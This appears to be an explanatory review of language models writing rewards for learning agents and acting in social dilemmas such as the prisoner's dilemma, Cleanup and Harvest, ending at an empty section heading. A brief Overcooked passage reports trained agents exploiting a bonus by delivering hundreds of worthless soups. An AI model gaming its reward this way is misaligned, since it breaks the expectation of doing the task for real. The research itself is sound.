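# Language models as reward designers and as agents in social dilemmas

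## Social dilemmas and how they differ from teamwork

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, but if all of them do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In overfishing, for example, each crew gains by catching a little more, but the fishery collapses if every crew does so. Pollution and the upkeep of shared irrigation have the same structure. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly through small games with numerical payoffs. Computer scientists now study them too, because software agents increasingly act alongside people and one another.

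*Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on AI and cooperation in such dilemmas. It proposed, among other directions for future work, two uses of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A language model could supply "prior knowledge for shaping agent rewards", meaning it would help set the numerical goals from which other agents learn. Or it could be the "backbone" of an agent and choose the actions itself.

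Mu and colleagues left both questions open. Researchers had already used language models to write rewards for tasks such as coordinating with people or precise control, but it was unclear how agents trained on such rewards would fare in a social dilemma. Others had tried language models as players and reached conflicting conclusions, perhaps because they worded their prompts differently. The survey also listed challenges that dilemmas add: building a reputation, identifying deception, avoiding exploitation, and encouraging cooperation through punishment. These challenges hardly arise in teamwork, for reasons a very small game can illustrate.

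### Two players, two choices

Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models. Each player can be thought of as starting with 1, and cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

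If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same choice, so two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Trust does not remove the incentive to defect, because A earns more by defecting even when certain that B will cooperate.

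The usual letters for the four payoffs are T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (3 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count a game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear. The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation earns players more than taking turns exploiting each other. In the running example, turn-taking would earn each player an average of 1.5 a round, against 2 for steady cooperation.

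In a prisoner's dilemma, both greed and fear give players reason to defect. Stag Hunt involves only fear, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate prefers to cooperate too, and defects only out of doubt. Leibo and colleagues include Stag Hunt among the dilemmas, whereas Tewolde and colleagues treat it as a coordination problem and use it as a baseline. How the game is classified matters less than what would remedy defection. Reassurance can be enough in Stag Hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where greed remains a reason to defect.

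The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, three players each hold one unit and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. If one player holds back while the other two contribute, that player ends with 2 and the contributors with 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. Taking a share without contributing is called free riding. Players gain by free riding because each unit in the pot returns only half a unit to its owner, although it returns one and a half to the group as a whole. The same conflict arises with any multiplier larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

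### Agents that learn, and agents that have read

Many experiments on social dilemmas use agents that start with no knowledge of the game. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training usually aims to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, the agents acted entirely at random at first and still did so a tenth of the time by the end of training. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of its environment, so its environment kept changing as the other agent learned.

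The reward function is the rule that turns events into that number, for instance 1 for every apple collected. A learning agent of this kind has no other goal, so a designer who changes the rule changes what the agent learns. This is reward shaping, and Mu and colleagues write its common form as

r_total = α · r_env + β · r_mot

where r_env is the reward from the environment, r_mot is an added motivation, and α and β are weights. One such motivation is a dislike of inequality, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted from behavioural economics. Part of their formula takes something off an agent's reward for every point by which it is ahead of the others. Apply that to the running example with a deduction of 0.5 per point. A lone defector is 3 points ahead, so the payoff of 3 shrinks to 1.5, less than the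 2 for mutual cooperation, and the greed is gone. The fear remains, because a player facing a defector still gets more by defecting. The shaped game is a Stag Hunt, and two agents that begin by defecting may well stay there.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of human writing to predict how a text continues. With further training it follows instructions, and it can then write program code or pick a move in a game described to it in words. Its training text includes quarrels about fairness, promises kept and broken, advice about neighbours, and many textbook treatments of the prisoner's dilemma. This gives it prior knowledge relevant to social dilemmas, which a reinforcement learner lacks at the start. That knowledge would inform any rewards the model writes, and an agent with a language model as its core would draw on it directly. It can also inflate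 a model's test results. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspected that the game's simplicity or its frequency in the training text contributed.

### Gathering and Cleanup

Cooperating is a single choice in the table above, but in less simplified settings it is a way of behaving over time that an agent has to learn, and agents can cooperate to different degrees. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It is played over many steps in a simulated world, in their case a two-dimensional grid.

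In their game Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of frames. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, and the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself, so the researchers counted frequent firing as defection and peaceful collecting as cooperation. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other and entered the average scores in a two-by-two table. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

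Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, is a public goods game on a grid. Five players collect apples worth 1 each from a field. The aquifer that waters the field is some distance away and slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just above that level, so no apples grow until someone leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples that then grow go to whoever is in the field. Players can also fire a penalty beam, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

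Both games remain in use, with small changes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) ran them with ten agents controlled by code that a language model wrote, and subtracted 1 from an agent's reward each time it used the cleaning beam. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) used a version for human players, who earned one point for every two apples they collected.

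To measure the incentive to free ride in Cleanup, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game in *SocialJax* and compared what cleaners and non-cleaners earned in groups with different numbers of each. In their version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. Once enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard, which is greed in the sense defined above. When they trained every agent only on its own reward, the river stayed dirty, no agent ate any apples, and the average return was 0.

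### Why meeting again can help

The argument for defection assumed that the players meet once. Suppose instead that after every round there is a chance δ, the continuation probability, that they play another. Suppose also that both follow grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, and then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and a player who defects now collects T once and P in every later round:

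T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiply both by (1 − δ) and rearrange, and cooperation is at least as good whenever

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the running example, this threshold is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5, which corresponds to a game that lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation doesn't require a long game. With δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, steady cooperation is worth 10 and defecting immediately is worth 7.

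Cooperation in a repeated game can depend on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because defection can't be punished later. Since both then expect defection in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that cooperation unravels this way only if the players can follow the chain of "I know that you know" all the way back to the first round. Better reasoning about others can therefore destroy cooperation that would have survived between players who reasoned less deeply.

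Grim trigger is also harsh, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating again. It did particularly well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and in the running example it requires the same δ of 0.5.

None of this guarantees cooperation, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change what the partner does later. Two players who always defect earn 5 each at δ = 0.8, half of what is available to them. Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of the grim-trigger result and note that it does not rule out permanent defection. Which equilibrium two agents reach depends on what they expect of each other, and knowledge from outside the game might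 change those expectations.

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both forms of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated others, and it can work even if the same two players never meet again. It requires that players can see enough of a new partner's past and are likely to play again with somebody. A player who defected last round may have been cheating a cooperator or punishing a cheat, and others can tell which only if they know whom that player was facing. A player who cooperates with everybody, including known defectors, is a subtler kind of free rider because they leave the punishing to others.

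### When everyone receives the same reward

If each player in the running example instead receives the total of both players' rewards, mutual cooperation gives each of them 4, a mixed outcome 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating then adds 1 to a player's own reward whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears. This is a fully cooperative setting, where the players are team-mates in the strict sense that they rank every outcome identically. Similar goals are not enough for this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that two agents who both want a prize only one of them can win have symmetric goals but are still rivals.

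When agents share a reward, nobody gains by free riding, because the group's loss is also the free rider's. Nobody gains by lying either, because a message that leads a partner into a worse action lowers the sender's own reward. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) divides failures of cooperation among self-interested agents into information problems, where somebody lacks or misreads a fact, and commitment problems, where nobody can credibly promise to act against their own interest. Commitment problems don't arise in a team, because teammates share the same interest, and they can ease information problems by talking. In a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, talking may make information problems worse, since an agent can gain by misreporting what it has seen.

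Teams still face two problems, coordination and credit assignment. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash still have to settle on a side of the road, and five agents in Cleanup who all want apples still have to settle who cleans. Credit assignment means working out whose action produced the reward. If all five agents receive the team's total reward, an idle agent's reward rises whenever the others do well, so it may never learn that it could have helped. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. It looks like free riding, but the idle agent would be better off working and has failed to learn this.

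To measure the loss this causes, Guo and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup and varied how much each agent valued another agent's reward relative to its own.

| Weight on another agent's reward | Mean return in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| 0 (own reward only) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1260 |
| 0.5 | 1780 |
| 0.75 | 1310 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 970 |

In Cleanup, turning the dilemma into a team game raised the group's return from zero, but a half-and-half mixture of individual and shared reward did almost twice as well as full sharing. The runs at 0.5 and 0.75 varied a good deal, so the exact peak is uncertain. Guo and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with credit assignment being easier when agents keep some stake of their own. Cleanup is unusual in this respect, since full sharing gave the best returns in two of their other games, where individual temptation was harder to overcome. A reward designer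 therefore has to decide how heavily each agent should weigh the others' rewards, and the right weight differs from game to game. In the running example, 0.5 is exactly the break-even point, because the cooperator gives up 1 and values the partner's gain of 2 at half.

Making agents more capable may not help equally in teamwork and in social dilemmas. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects coordination failures to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but warns that conflict between agents with different goals may get worse. In an early study, Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, but less in their hunting game Wolfpack, where working together is the harder skill. These networks were tiny by present standards and provide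 little direct evidence about language models, but the result suggests that added capability is used for whichever behaviour was previously too difficult.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting a particularly easy case that avoids much harder problems, and the four difficulties on Mu and colleagues' list are among them. The first is exploitation. In the running example, an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector earns 0 in every round while its partner earns 3, so a disposition to help is a liability unless the agent can also withdraw help. Reputation, the record that makes indirect reciprocity possible, gives agents a reason to behave well in front of future partners, but also a reason to appear better than they are.

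Once players in a social dilemma can make promises, they have a reason to deceive each other. Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't affect the payoffs. Such promises leave defection dominant even when both players have promised to cooperate, and a player who intends to defect has the most to gain from being believed. Punishment can change the payoffs, as the penalty beam in Cleanup does, but only the shooter loses reward by firing it, while everyone benefits if a free rider starts cleaning. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and each player is tempted to leave it to others. In a team with a fully shared reward, the fine of 50 would reduce every member's reward, including the shooter's.

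## Rewards written by a language model for other learning agents

A designer who wants learning agents to cooperate has to quantify things that people usually express in words, such as a fair share of the cleaning in Cleanup or how much one agent should care about another. Researchers have tried three ways of getting those numbers from a language model. The model can judge each episode after it ends and give the learning agent a reward of 1 or 0. It can write a reward function as code and revise it after seeing how the trained agents performed. It can also act as a tax authority that sets payments and penalties for a whole group and adjusts them as the group responds.

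In each case the language model writes the reward but does not play the game. The agents that play are usually small neural networks, and the reward is all they receive from the model. This work differs from training the language model itself on such rewards, and from Gallego's approach, in which the model writes the agents' policies.

### A language model as judge

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, put GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, in the place of the reward function. Their prompt has four parts:

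1. a description of the task
2. the user's objective, given as a few labelled examples or as a phrase
3. an account of the episode that has just ended, which a small program converts into text
4. a question asking whether that episode meets the objective

GPT-3 answers yes or no, and a hand-written parser turns the answer into 1 or 0. The learning agent updates on that number and plays again. The user writes the objective once, before training starts, and doesn't have to express it as a formula.

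One of Kwon and colleagues' tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair. Kwon and colleagues trained a responder to follow an imagined user's preferences, such as refusing offers below 30% of the sum, or below 60%. GPT-3 had to infer the rule from examples. With ten examples, it labelled outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary classifier trained on the same data. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate but the classifier did not. Without the explanation, GPT-3's label accuracy fell by 32% on average, and the accuracy of the trained agents fell by 29%.

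They also used four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. For these games, the prompt named an objective but gave GPT-3 no examples. The objectives were the greatest total welfare, equal rewards, the best result for the worse-off player (Rawlsian fairness), and Pareto-optimality, which means that neither player can gain without the other losing. The prompt listed the game's four outcomes. GPT-3 first completed a definition of the objective, then picked the outcomes that met it. A control prompt left out the objective and asked only what the two players should choose.

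| | Objective stated | No objective stated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-3's labels | 61% | 19% |
| Accuracy of the trained agents | 88% | 54% |

The agents scored higher than the labels they learned from because a set of labels counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, while an agent had to find only one correct outcome. When the researchers shuffled which actions led to which payoffs, label accuracy fell for most objectives, and GPT-3's lead over the control prompt shrank from 48 points to 36. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games with their usual payoffs. If so, some of its prior knowledge was memorized payoffs, which would be of little use in a game that nobody has written about.

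These numbers are weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma than they seem, because the learning agent in the matrix games chose among the four joint outcomes. It controlled both players and never faced a partner, so in the running example it could simply choose the outcome that gives each player 2. Two of the objectives can also be met without mutual cooperation. An agent could score perfectly on equality by having both players defect, since each would get 1. A lone defection is Pareto-optimal, because any change from it lowers the defector's payoff.

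Suppose instead that the agent controls only its own move, and that the judge gives a reward of 1 when the outcome has the greatest total welfare and 0 otherwise. In the running example, only mutual cooperation qualifies. Against a cooperator, the agent gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it no longer gains by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 whatever it does, so the reward would not teach it to stop cooperating with a partner who defects. A yes-or-no reward is too coarse for this, and Kwon and colleagues list binary rewards among their method's limitations.

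In their longest task, an agent called Alice negotiated with a fixed partner called Bob over books, hats and balls. Alice and Bob each had private values for the items, and GPT-3 rewarded Alice for negotiating in a style illustrated by three examples. GPT-3 labelled 90% of outcomes correctly, against 50% for the classifier. Agents trained to be push-overs ended about 3 points behind Bob. Agents trained to be competitive ended about 3 points ahead, but reached agreement only 88% of the time instead of always. In a small trial, ten people each picked a style, and four chose one like stubborn, competitive or ambitious.

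The language model therefore judges behavior by whatever objective it is given. Users want this from a negotiating agent, but it creates a social dilemma among the agents' owners. If every owner can choose their agent's objective, each may gain by choosing a selfish one, however well the language model can judge fairness.

### Reward functions as code

Asking a language model about every episode is slow and costly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, call it prohibitive when the queries come at every time step. *Eureka* (2023) avoids the problem by having the model write the reward function as a program, which then runs as often as training requires. Its search goes as follows:

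1. The language model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment.
2. It writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
3. A separate learning agent trains on each candidate.
4. A fitness function, which the user supplies, scores each trained agent on the task itself.
5. The best candidate goes back into the prompt with a summary of how its training went, and the model writes a new batch.

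After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the best reward function it has found. Liu and colleagues give the original settings as five rounds of 16 candidates, so one search requires up to 80 training runs. The summary in step 5 gives the model more information than a score alone. It tracks each component of the reward throughout training, which shows the model, for instance, that a bonus for speed rose while a penalty for falling never changed (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*).

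Su, Sun and Yu (2026) report in *The End of Reward Engineering* that the rewards from *Eureka* beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, by an average of 52%. However, Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate reward fails and that a user needs several runs to find a good one. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this instability to rewriting the whole program each round, which can discard pieces that worked. Their system keeps a pool of reusable reward components and returns to the previous pool after a bad round. It beat earlier methods by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. Su and colleagues argue that language will replace hand-written rewards in multi-agent systems too, but concede that direct multi-agent demonstrations remain limited.

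A social dilemma makes the fitness function hard to choose. As Cardenoso and Caarls point out, *Eureka* automates the refinement of a reward but not the decision about what counts as good performance. For a walking robot, distance covered is a good enough measure. For five agents in Cleanup, someone must first decide whether to count the apples of one agent or of the whole group. Counting one agent's apples favours rewards that produce free riders, while counting the group's favours rewards that produce cooperation. With the group count, however, if every agent in the trial trains on the same candidate reward, the agents may never meet a defector, and the winning reward can leave them helpless against one.

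### What a reward has to do about a defector

The running example shows why this matters. Let an agent's reward be its own payoff plus w times its partner's payoff. Cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 2, so it changes the shaped reward by

2w − 1

which is positive above the break-even weight of 1/2 from the first section. The partner's move does not appear in the expression. With w = 0.75, the agent's shaped rewards are:

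| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1.75 |

Cooperation is now better by 0.5 in both columns. Two such agents cooperate without needing trust or a second meeting, but such an agent also keeps cooperating with one that always defects. No fixed weight w removes the dilemma without making the agent exploitable, because the agent defects against everyone when w is below 1/2 and cooperates with everyone when w is above 1/2.

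An agent that can withdraw its help needs a weight, w, that depends on how the partner behaves. Suppose w starts at 0.75, and in each later round is 0.75 if the partner cooperated in the previous round and 0 if the partner defected. Cooperating is then better than defecting by 0.5 after the partner cooperates, and worse by 1 after the partner defects. An agent that looks one round ahead will therefore play tit-for-tat, and a defector can exploit it only once.

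This requires more than changing a number, because the agent must be able to observe and remember what its partner did, and the reward function must be able to tell cooperation from defection. That is easy in the prisoner's dilemma but harder in Cleanup, where an agent in the orchard may be free riding or may have just returned from cleaning the river, and the two places are far apart. The reward function also needs a rule for partners who defect to punish another agent's defection. A language model that can write code could do all of this, and its prior knowledge of how people judge one another might help with the rule about punishment. The Ultimatum Game agents of Kwon and colleagues already had a conditional reward of this kind, since they learned to refuse a partner's low offers and accept better ones, but they could see the offer before they had to act.

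A search like *Eureka* would have to be designed to look for conditional rewards. For example, in the repeated game with δ = 0.8, an agent's score could be the average of its expected totals against a copy of itself and against a permanent defector.

| Agent's behaviour | Against a copy | Against a defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always defects | 5 | 5 | 5 |
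| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 | 7 |

On play against copies alone, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat tie. The defector in the test set is what separates them.

### The hand-written alternative

Human researchers had written partly conditional rewards well before language models took up the job. The best known is inequity aversion, and in full it reads

uᵢ = rᵢ − [a / (N − 1)] · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [b / (N − 1)] · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

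where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sums run over the other N − 1 players, a is the weight on falling behind and b the weight on being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as reductive models of envy and guilt.

As the first section showed, guilt with b = 0.5 removes the greed from the running example but leaves the fear. Any b above 1/3 does the same. Envy adds to the fear, because it leaves a cheated cooperator with −3a instead of 0. Unlike the fixed weight, inequity aversion therefore favours cooperating only with cooperators.

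The drawback is that the agent cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate. With b = 0.5 and no envy, cooperating gives the higher expected reward when the chance of a cooperative partner is above 2/3. Adding envy at a = 1 raises that threshold to 8/9, because envy lowers the agent's reward when it cooperates and its partner defects.

Players in a grid world receive rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for less, and let each agent see everyone's total. Their strongest results came at a = 5 and b = 0.05. That b is far below the 1/3 of the one-shot game, so weights worked out from a small payoff table do not carry over to a game where the deduction applies at every step.

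Guilt and envy also suited different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into a pattern in which two did most of the cleaning and the group's return was high, while envy did not help. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never grow back once it is bare, envy worked, and one envious agent among five could be enough. That agent fined the over-harvesters, but the fines cancelled out much of the group's gain. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the signal works partly as an immediate warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

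Yet Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup needed a population almost entirely of them. This seems to conflict with the two-player calculations. A likely reason is that the formula compares incomes and ignores conduct. In a group, a guilty agent can be behind the free riders but ahead of a fellow cleaner, and its guilt towards that cleaner makes it return to cleaning the river, which also benefits the free riders.

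Other hand-written rewards for Cleanup are closer to judgments of conduct. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* describes one that rewards agents for matching how "nice" their co-players are, which makes them conditional cooperators, and another that rewards them for influencing what others do next. It also reports that groups with mixed social preferences collected more than groups with uniform ones. These human designs are fairly strong baselines, so a convincing test of Cleanup rewards written by a language model would include them.

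### Shaping that cannot help

One form of shaping comes with a guarantee against changing what agents ought to do, and for that very reason it is no use against a dilemma. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential. Each time the game moves from s to a new state s′, the agent receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent that reaches a promising state collects a bonus and pays it back on leaving. Added up over a whole episode, with each term discounted, the potentials cancel in pairs. If the final state has potential 0, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the episode began and not on anything the agent did.

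Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies of a single agent unchanged. Urgun and Gungor (2026) recount in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result in 2011 to the Nash equilibria of games with several agents. In the running example, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to all four of a player's payoffs, so defection is still better by 1 in both columns. To remove the dilemma, a reward has to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and potential-based shaping cannot do this because it leaves the equilibria unchanged.

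Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning. Where a cooperative equilibrium already exists, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ of at least 0.5, it may also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. But to change the incentives themselves, a language model has to use bonuses and penalties that are not guaranteed to preserve the game's equilibria, and someone then has to check what other behavior they encourage.

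### Taxes and subsidies for a whole group

A planner with power over everyone's rewards can change the payoffs that create the dilemma. In the running example, a subsidy of more than 1 for each act of cooperation makes cooperation dominant. If the planner has to raise its own money, it can tax defection and share the proceeds equally between the two players. The tax then has to be above 2, because a defector gets half of it back. These rates can be calculated because the payoffs are known, but in a simulated world the planner has to find the right rates by trying some and observing what the agents learn to do.

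Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a language model in *Large Legislative Models*. The prompt contains a description of the setting, every set of rates tried so far with its result, and a request for the next set. The model proposes rates, the agents train under them until their behaviour settles, and the researchers measure the planner's payoff, normally the total reward of all the agents. They then add the result to the prompt and ask again, without ever changing the model's weights.

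They tried this in three games that end badly when nobody intervenes:

- In Harvest, with seven agents, the planner set a tax in three tiers, depending on how many apples an agent had picked in the last ten steps.
- In Cleanup, also with seven agents, an apple was worth 0.1 and each act of cleaning cost 1. The planner set separate incentives for harvesting, for cleaning and for anything else.
- In Escape Room, two of five agents had to stand at the right lever before the other three could collect 10 each at the door. Moving costs 1, so no selfish agent goes to the lever.

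The language models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. Their competitors were AI Economist, a neural network that learns tax rates by reinforcement learning, and three bandit algorithms, which treat each possible set of rates as a separate option and track its payoff. The table gives the number of time steps each planner needed before its choices settled, followed by its final payoff.

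| Planner | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 steps; 46.4 | 90,000 steps; 35.6 | 32 steps; 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 steps; 44.4 | 89,000 steps; 39.2 | 34 steps; 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 steps; 44.7 | 2,465,000 steps; 43.9 | 5,050 steps; 23.5 |
| ε-greedy bandit | 587,000 steps; 44.0 | 2,003,000 steps; 38.2 | 4,840 steps; 24.0 |
| UCB bandit | 1,574,000 steps; 47.5 | did not settle; 25.9 | 4,301 steps; 26.4 |

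A third bandit, Thompson sampling, was slower than these in Harvest and Escape Room. MetaGrad, which tries to compute how a change in incentives will alter the agents' learning, did not settle in any game, but because of its computational demands, the researchers gave it much less agent training per step than the others. The step counts include only the episodes used to measure each set of rates, not the agents' retraining, but Gasztowtt and colleagues found the same overall trends when they included the retraining.

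The language models' advantage is speed, since they needed about 1/25 as many steps as AI Economist in Cleanup and a far smaller fraction in Escape Room. Their final payoffs were about as good as the other methods' in two games but clearly worse than AI Economist's in Cleanup.

AI Economist ended up adding 2.75 for each act of cleaning, while Gemini stopped at about 2. The researchers noticed that the models avoided extreme rates, especially when the rewarded act did not itself produce the payoff, as when a planner rewards cleaning in order to get apples. Every public good has this structure, since the contribution and the benefit happen in different places. The researchers also saw the models get stuck making small changes to earlier rates when a large one was needed.

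To test whether prior knowledge accounted for the speed, the researchers removed the description of the setting and asked the models to maximize an unspecified function. Performance dropped in all three games with both models. This is the most direct evidence so far that knowledge from a language model's training helps in a dilemma, but it doesn't show which part of that knowledge helps. The description contains the rules of the game, and a planner that knows dirty water stops apples growing has an advantage even if it knows nothing about human norms.

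A planner can also influence players without changing their payoffs. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a language model changes only the players' general instructions and how they communicate, and the paper leaves changes to payoffs for future work. Players may also offer each other payments by contract, without a planner.

### Workers who are language models too

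*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates income tax in an economy of 100 workers. Each worker is a language model with a short biography and a level of skill drawn from US census data, and chooses how many hours to work. A planner, also a language model, sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among everyone. The planner and workers adjust by reading a record of what happened before, while their weights stay fixed. They all use Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model.

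The planner tried to maximize the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income so that poorer workers counted for more. It could change each tax rate by at most 20 percentage points a year. The researchers compared its taxes with actual US federal rates and with a schedule based on the work of economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula derives tax rates from how strongly earnings respond to them.

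With the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the federal rates, and the Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez-style schedule also did better with three brackets and workers who follow a standard utility function. These results conflict with the claim in the abstract that the planner improves on Saez. However, the Saez schedules had an advantage, because Karten and colleagues found them by starting from the planner's solution and improving on it.

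Timing mattered as much as the choice of rates. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps and 90% when it waited 128 steps. Workers needed about 120 steps to adapt, so a faster planner was using data on reactions to taxes it had already replaced. Any planner that sets rewards for learning agents faces the same problem. Wording also affected the planner's result, which fell from 85% to 63% without the sentences telling it to stick with rates that had worked.

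This taxation problem is only partly a social dilemma. Everyone would like others to pay, but the planner's main task is to weigh redistribution against the incentive to work, and workers aren't failing to cooperate. The voting experiment is more relevant. When workers elected the planner, two members of a three-person society kept voting each other in, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. The language model's knowledge of fairness did not prevent this. A planner that can fix a social dilemma can also serve a majority at everyone else's expense.

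### The same methods in a team

The most careful recent study of rewards written by a language model concerns agents that share a goal. Urgun and Gungor used two kitchens from the game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup, and a foraging game in which two agents must lift food together. Their language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, revises a reward program much as in *Eureka*, but it also receives measurements of what the program encourages, such as whether it rewards useless acts or which agent gets the credit when two achieve something together.

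The game's built-in bonuses show why such measurements are useful. A cook gets a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even one that nobody ordered. In one kitchen, agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups over 150 episodes, all worthless. Most contained a single onion instead of the required three.

With the measurements, the language model found rewards that earned an average of 87.2 in that kitchen. Without them, the same model with the same tools reached 37.3, compared with 65.1 for an adapted version of *Eureka* and 65.6 for a hand-written reward. Results varied a lot between runs, and with twice the training the lead over the adapted *Eureka* shrank to 4.9 (168.0 against 163.1), well within the noise. The measurements seem to have made good rewards quicker and more reliable to find, but it isn't clear that they made the final rewards better.

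In this kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, and only one of them can reach the ingredients. Urgun and Gungor changed the winning reward so that the cook who put an ingredient in the pot got all the credit for it and the partner who had passed it over got none. The team's total reward stayed the same, but the average return fell to 0.4 because the partner stopped passing ingredients. The same change to the hand-written reward had the same result.

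Individual bonuses had, in effect, given two agents with a common goal separate interests. The remedy was to share the credit, which does not tempt anyone in a team to free ride. In a dilemma, however, shared credit works like the weight w, because it makes the agent's reward depend partly on what others get, and a free rider benefits from that.

A team also has an obvious fitness function. Urgun and Gungor chose the final reward by deliveries and food collected, which are goals that both agents share. They measured whether a reward favours useful acts and divides credit sensibly. A study of a social dilemma would also need to measure how the trained agent treats a partner who contributes nothing, which Urgun and Gungor had no reason to do.

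### Partners outside the planner's reach

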